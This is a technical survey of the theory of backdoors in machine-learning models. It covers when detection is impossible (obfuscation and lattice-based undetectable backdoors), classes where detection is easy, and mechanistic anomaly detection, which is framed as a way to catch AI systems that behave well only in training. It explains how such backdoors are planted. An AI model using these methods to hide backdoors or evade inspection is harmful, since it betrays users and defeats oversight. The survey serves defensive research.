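The theorem needs some unproved assumption, because it would fail if P equalled NP. A polynomial-time learner could then take any sample labelled by a small circuit and find a small circuit that fits it. Polynomial-size circuits would therefore be efficiently PAC learnable, and so efficiently defendable by Christiano and colleagues' result. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but proving this would also prove that P differs from NP.

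Indistinguishability obfuscation has a shorter and less settled history. Barak and colleagues defined it in 2001, and Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, without a proof that it was secure. Later proposals relied on assumptions that researchers had invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction whose security follows from problems that researchers had already studied for other reasons. It uses four assumptions:

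- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields. An attacker sees random linear equations in secret numbers, and a small fraction of the answers have random errors. The attacker can't tell these answers from random ones.
- Learning with errors (LWE), which is similar, except that small errors affect the answers generally.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator. It stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some τ > 0, and each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.
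- An assumption about bilinear groups, a kind of algebraic structure common in cryptography. Given a generator g raised to the powers x and y, an attacker can't tell g^(xy) from g raised to a random power.

The construction requires all four problems to be hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The researchers who devised it removed the need for LWE in 2022. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the simple generator with a second version of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

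The backdoor proof needs a weaker guarantee from the obfuscator than many other applications do. It punctures one input and uses the obfuscator's guarantee once, so security against polynomial-time attacks is enough. Other proofs change an obfuscated program one input at a time, and with 2ⁿ inputs even tiny differences can add up. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in several applications by changing the program on all its inputs at once.

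A defender with a quantum computer could break one of the assumptions behind the 2021 and 2022 constructions in polynomial time, as Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) note. That assumption concerns bilinear groups, and Ragavan and colleagues' version also uses it. Other researchers have tried to build obfuscators from LWE with extra hints about the errors. Hsieh, Jain and Lin write in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that later attacks exposed structural weaknesses in the assumptions behind those attempts, and they propose a new assumption.

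The attack obfuscates only pseudorandom functions and slightly altered versions of them, but an obfuscator limited to these may be no easier to build than a general one. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, if LWE is hard enough, a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would lead to one for all circuits. The paper also calls the existence of quantum-resistant obfuscation the main open question in the field. The cap has reasonable support for detectors run on ordinary computers, but nobody has yet derived it from well-studied assumptions for detectors run on quantum computers.

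### Obfuscation in trained networks

ARC notes that Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. An attacker who can choose the weights could translate an obfuscated circuit into a network gate by gate, and the translation would not help the defender. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but they add that a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers still struggle to understand how trained networks compute their outputs, so a backdoor mechanism could be hard to find even if nobody hid it deliberately.

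This reply makes the concern plausible, but it is much weaker than the theorem, because an efficient detector might still find a backdoor in a network that is hard to understand. DFBScanner, for example, finds many known backdoors without explaining what the network computes.

The attack also uses an original function whose labels look random, whereas a useful classifier, such as one for road signs, gives predictable labels to most photographs. If the defender can learn f efficiently from examples, learn-and-vote still works for small enough ε, however well the attacker has obfuscated f*.

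A classifier could be predictable on most inputs and pseudorandom on a few. If the pseudorandom inputs had a total probability of 1% under D, the attacker could use the obfuscation attack only in rounds where the trigger was one of them. The defender could win at most half of those rounds and all of the others, so the cap would be about 99.5%.

The attack also depends on the defender not knowing K. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the original, unpunctured key could detect the trigger by computing C_K(x′) and rejecting if the result differs from f′(x′). This test takes one evaluation of the pseudorandom function and never gives a wrong answer.

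ARC therefore suggests that developers, who can observe how training produces a model, might use that record to detect a backdoor they couldn't find in the finished network. ARC also proposes a variant of the game that would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether such information would make detection feasible in general. Unlike the key K, which immediately gives the correct label for every input, a training record contains data and intermediate models, from which the defender would still have to work out what a clean model would have done.

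## Function classes where detection is easy: random functions and decision trees

If the class contains every polynomial-size circuit, an attacker can keep any fast detector's accuracy close to that of random guessing. Smaller classes can give the attacker far fewer options. Every class that a fast algorithm can learn also has a fast detector, and Christiano and colleagues show that a fast detector can also exist for a class that no fast algorithm can learn.

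### Random functions

The first example uses a random oracle, an idealised table that holds the result of one fair coin toss for every string of bits. Everyone sees the same table and can look up any entry. The class contains one function for each n-bit key K. To label an input x, the function looks up the entry for K followed by x, so no two functions use the same entry.

With 20-bit keys and inputs, the class has 1,048,576 functions on 1,048,576 inputs. The outputs of two functions on the same input are independent coin tosses, so the functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The chance that any of the roughly 550 billion pairs of functions disagrees on fewer than 49% of inputs is below 10⁻⁷⁹. If D is uniform and ε is 0.01, the attacker therefore has no valid f* for any trigger, and a defender who always accepts wins every round.

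The shattered-set attack also starts from a random function, but that function has close neighbours. A shattered set of 20 points has 1,048,576 labellings too, and each has 20 neighbours that differ from it at a single point. The oracle's functions label a million inputs instead of 20, so the class contains only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, and even the closest two functions disagree on almost half of the inputs.

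An attack can work with very few functions if they are close enough to each other. *MAD Agenda*, a researcher's notes on related problems, lists four functions whose labels on six inputs are 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001. For any of these functions and any of the six inputs, another function on the list differs on that input and exactly two others. If D is uniform over these inputs and ε is 1/2, an attacker who draws f at random and switches to that other function limits every detector to a success probability of 1/2.

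### Distributions chosen after the table

The attacker in the game can read the oracle's table before choosing D. For example, the attacker could pick two functions and make D uniform over the inputs where they agree and one input where they disagree. The two functions are then very close under D, but the backdoor works for only one trigger, which is almost never drawn from D.

Christiano and colleagues' written proof bounds the distance between functions for a D fixed before the coin tosses. A counting argument extends the result to every D. Fix f and D, and let q be the total probability of the triggers that have a valid f*. Pick one of these triggers, x₁, and a valid function f₁ that changes its label. Then pick another of these triggers, x₂, whose label f₁ doesn't change, and a valid function f₂ that does change it. Continue until each of these triggers has its label changed by at least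 one chosen function. Each function changes the labels of inputs with total probability at most ε, so there are at least q/ε chosen functions.

In a list of t entries, each fᵢ must disagree with f at xᵢ, and every earlier function must agree with f there. A given list meets these conditions only if t(t + 1)/2 independent coin tosses come out a particular way, which has probability 2^(−t(t+1)/2). There are at most 2^(n(2t+1)) possible lists. For t = 5n, the chance that any of them meets the conditions is below 2^(−2.5n²), or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ when n = 20.

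So q is almost certainly below 5nε, and a defender who always accepts loses less than a 2.5nε fraction of rounds against any D. With n = 20 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.5%. The class has VC dimension between 16 and 20 for 20-bit inputs, so the shattered-set cap still applies. At this ε, however, the cap only rules out guarantees above about 99.93%.

### Why nobody can learn them quickly

The labels of a random function f are independent coin tosses, so seeing some of them doesn't help a learner predict any other. Christiano and colleagues prove this by counting hypotheses. An algorithm that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps can output at most 2^(1.5ⁿ) hypotheses. A fixed hypothesis matches a random function on at least three-quarters of inputs with probability at most exp(−2^(n−3)). For n = 20, there are about 2³³²⁵ hypotheses, and each reaches that accuracy with probability at most e^(−131,072), so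 almost certainly none of them does.

This count covers hypotheses that don't read the table. A hypothesis that does could contain the key K, but the learner would first have to find K by trying keys. In 1.5ⁿ steps, it could try at most a 0.75ⁿ fraction of the keys, which is about one in 10¹⁶ for n = 128.

### A backdoor written in plain view

Accepting every function works here only because the attacker has almost no valid backdoors. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class so that, under a uniform D, a valid backdoor exists for every trigger. Each function's description now consists of a key K, an input a and a bit y. The function outputs y on a, and on every other input it outputs the value from the table with key K.

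Given x*, the attacker keeps K, sets a to x* and sets y to the opposite of f(x*). The new function differs from f at x* and possibly at f's own special input, so it is valid under the uniform distribution whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ. The detector reads a from the description and rejects if x′ equals a. In a clean round, it raises a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

An attacker who chooses *D* could cause many false alarms by making the input *a* common. The defender can prevent this by drawing samples from *D* and accepting *x′* if it appears among them. If *ε* is one in a million and the defender draws 1,000 samples, a valid trigger appears among them with probability at most 0.1%. The chance that a clean input equals *a* and the samples don't include *a* is below 0.04%.

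Learning this class is as hard as before, but detection is easy because the exception is visible in every function's description. If the class allowed unrestricted circuits, the attacker could hide a similar exception by obfuscating the circuit. Whether a class is efficiently defendable therefore depends both on which functions it contains and on how they are described.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at each node, goes left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the label stored at the leaf it reaches. Its size is its number of leaves.

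Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples, but one exists for learners who can request labels for inputs they choose. A defender can get these labels by running the model, so learning already gives an efficient detector under the uniform distribution. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses parity functions to illustrate the advantage of choosing inputs. A parity function indicates whether a certain set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. When some labels are wrong, a fast algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can learn parity functions from chosen inputs, but cryptographers believe that no fast algorithm can learn them from random examples.

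The detector that Christiano and colleagues propose for trees doesn't learn anything. It follows x′ down the tree f′ and counts the different bits that the tree reads on the way. This count is the depth of the leaf. If the trees have at most s leaves, the detector rejects when

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s.

The test takes about as long as computing one label and needs no samples. When D is uniform and ε is below δ²/s², it wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

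The proof starts with a clean round. Under the uniform distribution, a random input reaches a given leaf of depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A false alarm occurs only if x reaches a leaf whose probability is at most δ/s. The tree has at most s leaves, so such leaves have a total probability of at most δ.

In a backdoored round, x* reaches one leaf of f, at depth k, and one leaf of f*, at depth k*. Since x* is random and f was fixed first, the same count shows that 2⁻ᵏ is above δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. Every input that reaches both of these leaves gets the same outputs from f and f* as x* does, so the two functions disagree on all such inputs. If f* is valid, the total probability of these inputs is at most ε.

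An input reaches both leaves if it matches x* on every bit that the two trees read on the way. There are at most k + k* such bits, so

2^(−(k + k*)) ≤ ε.

Because 2⁻ᵏ > δ/s, we have 2^(−k*) < εs/δ. If ε < δ²/s², then 2^(−k*) < δ/s, so the detector rejects.

For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the threshold δ/s is 10⁻⁵. Since 2⁻¹⁶ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2⁻¹⁷ is about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, the detector rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or deeper. The 99% guarantee holds for ε below 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose inputs have 40 bits and x* reaches a leaf of f at depth 10. About a billion inputs reach that leaf, but the attacker may change the labels of at most 109, so f* must test at least 24 other bits before it mislabels x*. This puts the trigger well past depth 17.

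The learn-and-vote detector can handle backdoors with a larger ε than the depth test can. This class contains fewer than (8n)^s functions, so for 40-bit inputs and 1,000 leaves the VC dimension is at most about 8,300. With unlimited time, learn-and-vote guarantees a 99% success rate for ε up to about 8 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 800 times the limit for the depth test. The depth test, however, needs only one pass through a tree instead of a huge amount of learning.

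### Why the depth test needs a uniform distribution

The proof uses the uniform distribution to turn the number of bits read into a probability. Under another distribution, an input can be extremely unlikely to reach a shallow leaf. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and D is uniform over the 41 billion inputs with exactly four 1s. The original function f always outputs 0. Given a trigger x*, the attacker builds a tree that checks the four positions where x* has a 1 and outputs 1 only if the input has a 1 in all of them. This tree has five leaves, and among the inputs that D produces, it differs from f only on x*. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth 4, so the depth test misses the backdoor for every choice of x*.

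The defender could instead use samples to estimate how often inputs reach the leaf, which would catch this attack, but a small change to the attack defeats that test too. Suppose each input has one more bit, and D produces the input of all 1s half the time. Otherwise, D produces an input with four 1s as before, with the new bit set to 0. The original function outputs the new bit. The attacker uses the same five-leaf tree as before, which gives the all-1s input its correct label. That input shares a leaf with the trigger, so more than half of the inputs drawn from D reach the trigger's leaf.

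Christiano and colleagues suspect that tests like theirs would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even when D isn't uniform. These examples show that such a test would need to measure more than how rarely inputs reach a leaf.

### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the structure of f′ to examine how the function computes its output. The depth test is mechanistic, and it runs the tree only on x′. Learn-and-vote is not mechanistic, because it uses the model only to label inputs and doesn't need the model's description.

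The paper considers mechanistic defences because backdoored models are analogous to AI systems that behave well only in training. If ordinary learning produced such a system, a detector that trains new models may reproduce the problem. A detector might avoid this if it could find the part of the computation that recognises training.

The depth test has a natural counterpart for formulas built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The defender would record the combination of bits that each gate receives when the formula processes x′, and would reject if any gate's combination is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this test misses.

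His original function is x_(n−1) AND x_n. Writing ∨ for OR and placing terms side by side for AND, his backdoored formula for n = 4 is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, which differs from the original function x₃x₄ only on the input 1110. For larger n, the formula repeats the same step for each additional bit, and the trigger is always a row of 1s followed by a 0.

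The formula carries a running value from one step to the next. When x_n is 1, the running value equals the last bit read, so it is 1 half the time. When x_n is 0, it stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. The trigger keeps the value at 1 to the end while x_n is 0, which is very rare, but no single gate receives an unusual input, because on random inputs every gate receives each of its four possible input combinations with probability at least 1/8.

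The same method works for half of all triggers, because negating any of the first n − 2 bits or swapping the last two leaves the original function unchanged.

The backdoor becomes visible if the defender rewrites the formula as x₁x₂…x_(n−1) ∨ x_(n−1)x_n. The first part outputs 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs, or about one in 550 billion for n = 40. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might rewrite the formula before testing it, but they don't give a general method. If the obfuscation attack's cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast method can always expose the backdoor in unrestricted circuits.

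Researchers have also built mechanistic detectors for neural networks. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) samples many slightly altered versions of a network's weights and tracks how the loss changes on the suspect input and on a small set of trusted inputs. If the network processes the suspect input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on some of the trusted inputs. A weak correlation suggests that the network is using a different mechanism. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the detector had an average defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

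Their explanation resembles the argument about deep leaves. A backdoor that doesn't harm ordinary accuracy should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary predictions. For networks, this argument is a sketch supported by experiments, and it doesn't guarantee detection against every valid attacker as the tree theorem does. Other results have been less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks. In a later essay, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the general idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

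### Two open questions

The random-function class depends on an oracle that real computers don't have. One could draw the oracle's outputs once and store them in a table, but the table would have 2^(2n) entries, which would take about 137 gigabytes for n = 20 and far exceed any possible storage for n = 128. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function can replace the table. Their Conjecture 5.4 is that, if one-way functions exist, some class of functions computable in polynomial time is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

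Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn, but they may not be easy to defend. Their security is a property of a randomly chosen key, so it doesn't rule out two particular keys giving almost identical functions. For example, we could extend the key with a random input a and a bit y, and make the function output y on a. No efficient test could detect the change without guessing a, yet for every function, the class would contain others that differ from it at a single input. Christiano and colleagues think adapting their proof might not be too hard, but they leave it open.

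In Question 7.1, Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, under reasonable assumptions about which problems are hard. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and these circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. If they are efficiently defendable, they would be a natural class where detection is possible but learning isn't. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge for later work.

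There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can learn these circuits. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a result of Naor and Reingold about circuits made of majority gates, each of which outputs the more common bit among its inputs. If factoring certain integers is hard enough, such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions using only five layers of gates. Learning them is then infeasible even when the learner chooses the inputs and D is uniform. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) builds pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from other standard assumptions. A fast defender therefore can't rely on learning for this class.

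The obfuscation attack doesn't settle the question either, because the attacker would need obfuscated circuits of logarithmic depth, and the obfuscator in the theorem guarantees only polynomial size. As of October 2026, both the conjecture and the question appear to be open in the published literature.

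## Detecting a backdoored neural network without a suspect input

The detectors described so far mostly receive a suspect input together with the model. A customer who has just downloaded a network has no such input and wants to know whether the network is safe to use. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be undetectable to every efficient defender who has only the model. This result is why Christiano and colleagues turned to runtime detection.

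One example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from the firm. But the firm could still sell applicants a service that alters a few low-order digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier approves the loan.

### Two training procedures

Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training algorithm with an attacker's algorithm. Both draw labelled examples and return a classifier, but the attacker's algorithm also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and quickly find a nearby input x′ that the backdoored classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if the honest and backdoored classifiers are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for defenders who can only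 run the classifier on inputs they choose, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for defenders who can see every weight.

In the main game, the trigger is one random input. Here the attacker chooses the triggers and can make one from any input, but the defender never sees them. The defender also compares two random training procedures instead of f and f*. If P is the distribution of honest models and Q the distribution of backdoored ones, the (1 + TV)/2 bound applies directly to P and Q.

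A white-box undetectable backdoor is possible only if honest training involves some randomness. If honest training always produced the same network from the same data, a defender with that data could repeat the training and compare the weights. The white-box attacks below exploit the random numbers that training uses.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

The black-box result applies to any classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input's coordinates into t groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The altered network counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even, whichever the group's secret bit requires. If every group passes, the network outputs a label that the attacker encoded in the sign of one reserved coordinate. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original classifier.

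With t = 128, the chance that the secret bits fit a given test input is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most 128 coordinates, plus the reserved one if necessary. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggers can find the secret bits.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the parity check with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody without the private key can efficiently forge a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. The altered network contains the public key but not the private key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and switches to the attacker's chosen output only if the signature is valid.

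A defender would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. No efficient procedure can forge one, even with the network's full description. The two networks therefore have practically the same accuracy, and no efficient black-box test can distinguish them. Someone who has seen many triggers still can't make a new one, a property the paper calls non-replicability. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a much weaker assumption than that an obfuscator exists.

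A defender who reads the weights may recognise the signature check, so this backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. The paper describes lattice-based signature checks that fit into a network of about four layers and look more like ordinary neural computation, but it doesn't prove that a defender would miss them. It also notes that obfuscating the altered network would not easily solve this, since the standard guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable. That guarantee only compares obfuscated circuits with each other, and an honestly trained network isn't obfuscated.

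### A backdoor in the random features

The white-box result concerns a particular learning method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The method builds a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers, bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Training leaves these units fixed and learns only a weight wᵢ for each one. The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum of the φᵢ(x).

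The attacker chooses a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. The attacker carries out the rest of training honestly. To change the label of x, the attacker adds k to it. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by very nearly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign.

For example, suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 and ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 3.5. The unit outputs cos(0.2π), or about 0.81, on x and cos(7.2π), or about −0.81, on x + k. All the other units reverse too, so the weighted sum changes sign and the label flips. The reversal is only approximate, so the proof assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero.

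The secret vector k can be small. For inputs with n coordinates and any whole number c, the attacker can choose k so that it changes at most n^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2n^(1/(2c)). With n = 10,000 and c = 2, k changes at most 100 coordinates and has length 20.

Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". Without k, no efficient procedure can distinguish them from ordinary Gaussian vectors if the continuous learning with errors problem is hard.

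To prove that the whole network is undetectable, suppose a detector could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. Given a batch of vectors from one of the two distributions, we could use them as the hidden units, run the rest of the training ourselves and give the resulting network to the detector. From its output, we could tell which distribution the vectors came from, which is assumed to be infeasible. The same argument applies if the detector is also given the training data, because the attacker hasn't changed the data. Methods such as spectral signatures therefore can't find this backdoor unless they also solve the underlying problem.

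The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random units stay fixed. An appendix gives a similar result for one-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption. The theorem also limits only efficient detectors. A large enough network contains enough vectors to identify their hidden structure, so a defender with unlimited time could find it by search. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees both x and x + k can subtract to get k.

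### A backdoor that unlimited time barely helps to detect

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) places no limit on the detector's computing time and allows networks with many layers. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, which make a small change to the input cause a large change in the output, its backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost identical outputs. This could help an attacker make a recognition system treat one thing as another.

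The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries are independent Gaussian random numbers, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
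- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason for each. Random matrices of this kind shrink the data while roughly preserving distances. Other researchers already limit how far layers can stretch distances to make networks more robust, and computers already store images and text as whole numbers.

The second constraint excludes many ordinary classifiers. A layer that reduces 256 numbers to ten class scores must give some different inputs the same scores, so it isn't bi-Lipschitz. The theorem instead covers embedding networks, which turn an input into a list of numbers that other software can compare or classify.

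The attacker picks a random vector z whose n entries are each 1 or −1. They draw each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, subject to the condition that its inner product with z is at most κ√n in absolute value, where κ is a tiny number, about 2^(−n/m). A standard formula for Gaussian vectors makes this fast because the attacker doesn't have to discard failed draws. Training then continues as usual.

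Since Az is almost zero, A(x + z) almost equals Ax for every input x. The later layers can't amplify this small difference much, so the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output. For images with a million pixels and a first layer with 1,000 rows, κ is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Changing every pixel by 1 in a random pattern would typically change the first layer's output by about 32,000, but adding z changes it by almost nothing.

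### Why the honest and backdoored matrices look alike

An honest matrix usually has vectors like z too. Each of the 2ⁿ patterns of 1s and −1s has a tiny chance of giving a product close to zero in all m rows, but there are so many patterns that some probably succeed. Let N(A) be the number of successful patterns for a matrix A. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the attacker's method produces A with probability density proportional to the honest density times N(A).

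Suppose honest training chooses between two matrices with equal probability, and the first has one successful pattern while the second has three. An attacker who starts from a random pattern is three times as likely to end up with the second matrix as the first, so the second matrix's probability rises from 50% to 75%. The total variation distance is 0.25, and the best detector would be right 62.5% of the time. If the two matrices had 99 and 101 successful patterns, the distance would be 0.005 and the best detector would be right 50.25% of the time.

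The main part of the proof therefore shows that N(A) varies little from one honest matrix to another. It compares the average of N(A)² with the square of the average of N(A), since the two are equal only if N(A) is constant. Their ratio exceeds 1 by an amount of order (m/n)·log(n/m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially as m grows. It follows that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is

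Õ(√(m/n)),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The later layers can't increase this distance, because the attacker produces them from A in the same way as an honest trainer.

This part of the theorem holds without a cryptographic assumption and limits every detector, regardless of running time. When m/n is small, the best detector is right only slightly more than half the time. A defender with unlimited time can find z by trying every pattern, but honestly generated matrices also have such patterns, so finding one is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

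The bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). The test sums the squared entries of A. For an honest matrix, this sum averages mn. In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the average by about m. With m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the drop is about 2% of the sum's standard deviation, and the test is right about 50.4% of the time. The theorem allows better tests, but they can improve on the √(m/n) rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

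### Backdoor strength

An undetectable key is useful only if other people can't get the same effect without it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage using two distances, δ₀ and δ₁. δ₀ is the largest distance the key can produce between the outputs for any input x and its partner x + z. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find two different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀. A strength of 1,000 means that the key always brings two outputs at least 1,000 times closer together than anyone can feasibly bring them without it. A backdoor with strength below 1 gives its owner no demonstrated advantage.

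For a network with L layers, the theorem gives a strength of at least order

a^L · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+τ) · γ^(L−1)),

for any τ > 0. Here a is the slope that each activation function applies to negative numbers, and γ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions. In the example with a million pixels and 1,000 rows, suppose the network has ten layers, a = 0.01 and γ = 1. The ten layers reduce the strength by a factor of 10²⁰, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, so the formula still gives roughly 10²⁷⁶, apart from constant factors.

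The 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features has a strength below 1, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. This means that a user without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special power over the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse what users could achieve without the key in that construction.

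### From random matrices to worst-case lattices

The strength guarantee, unlike the bound on detection, needs a cryptographic assumption. If a user finds two different inputs with nearly equal outputs, A must send their difference to a point near zero, because the later layers can't shrink distances by much. The user has therefore found a list of bounded integers, not all zero, whose product with a random matrix is very small. The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time procedure can find such a list with a product below a certain size.

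With m = 1,000 rows and n = 1,000,000 columns, suitable patterns exist for κ around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the best known efficient algorithm for finding patterns of 1s and −1s only reaches κ of order √(m/n), or about 0.03.

The assumption follows from the hardness of lattice problems. A lattice is the set of points we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors. One standard problem is to estimate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, to within a factor polynomial in the dimension. Another is to find a full set of independent short vectors. Both problems are easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method that solves either one for every lattice in hundreds of dimensions.

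The user faces a random matrix, and problems that are hard in the worst case can still be easy for random instances. Lattice problems are unusual because researchers have proved that worst-case hardness implies hardness for random instances. An efficient procedure that solved the random matrix problem with noticeable probability would give an efficient procedure for approximate lattice problems on every lattice. Continuous learning with errors, the problem behind the 2022 result, has a similar reduction, which uses a quantum computer. Both results therefore rest on the kind of assumption that supports current post-quantum cryptography, unlike the best-supported obfuscators.

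These reductions concern honest random matrices, but the user holds a backdoored one. To extend the reductions to backdoored matrices, Bogdanov and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure than total variation distance that comes from the same calculation with N(A)². When the divergence is close to zero, a procedure that succeeds on 1% of backdoored matrices must succeed on nearly 0.01% of honest ones, the square of 1%, which is enough to contradict the lattice assumption. A small total variation distance isn't enough, because if it were 1%, a procedure might succeed on 1% of backdoored matrices and never on honest ones.

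### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. A linear classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer so that the backdoor pattern wouldn't push pixels out of range. The network's outputs for a picture and its backdoored partner could be orders of magnitude closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of the same kind of clothing.

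The network satisfies the three constraints, but it is too small for the theorem to give much protection. Its first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns, so √(m/n) is 0.57. If κ is small, the sum-of-squares test alone should be right about 58% of the time. The strength formula gives a value well below 1 even before we account for the later layers. The researchers describe the network as a proof of concept and leave exact detection bounds for particular network sizes to future work.

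They also tested how small a product a user could find without the key. They ran three search methods on single random matrices with 100 columns and compared the smallest product any of them found with the product for the planted pattern.

| Rows | Planted pattern | Best result without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The key does roughly 200 to 400 million times better than the search methods, though this doesn't rule out a better method. A fourth method, the LLL algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, can recover the planted pattern if κ is small enough, but the researchers could test it only for matrices with up to 50 columns.

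The backdoors in the table are also much stronger than those the theorem covers. With 100 columns and 30 rows, the proof of undetectability requires κ to be around 0.1, but the experiment used about 10⁻⁹. Honest matrices almost never have a pattern that good, so a defender with unlimited time could search for one and reject the model if they found it. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would, but they leave the question open.

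### Obfuscated networks and pretrained classifiers

In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the 2022 work to a class of neural networks and to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They use indistinguishability obfuscation to turn black-box guarantees into white-box ones. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in this result must also contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore applies to a defender who expects an obfuscated network and has to decide whether it has a backdoor. Few customers would expect an obfuscated network, and current obfuscators are far too slow for practical use.

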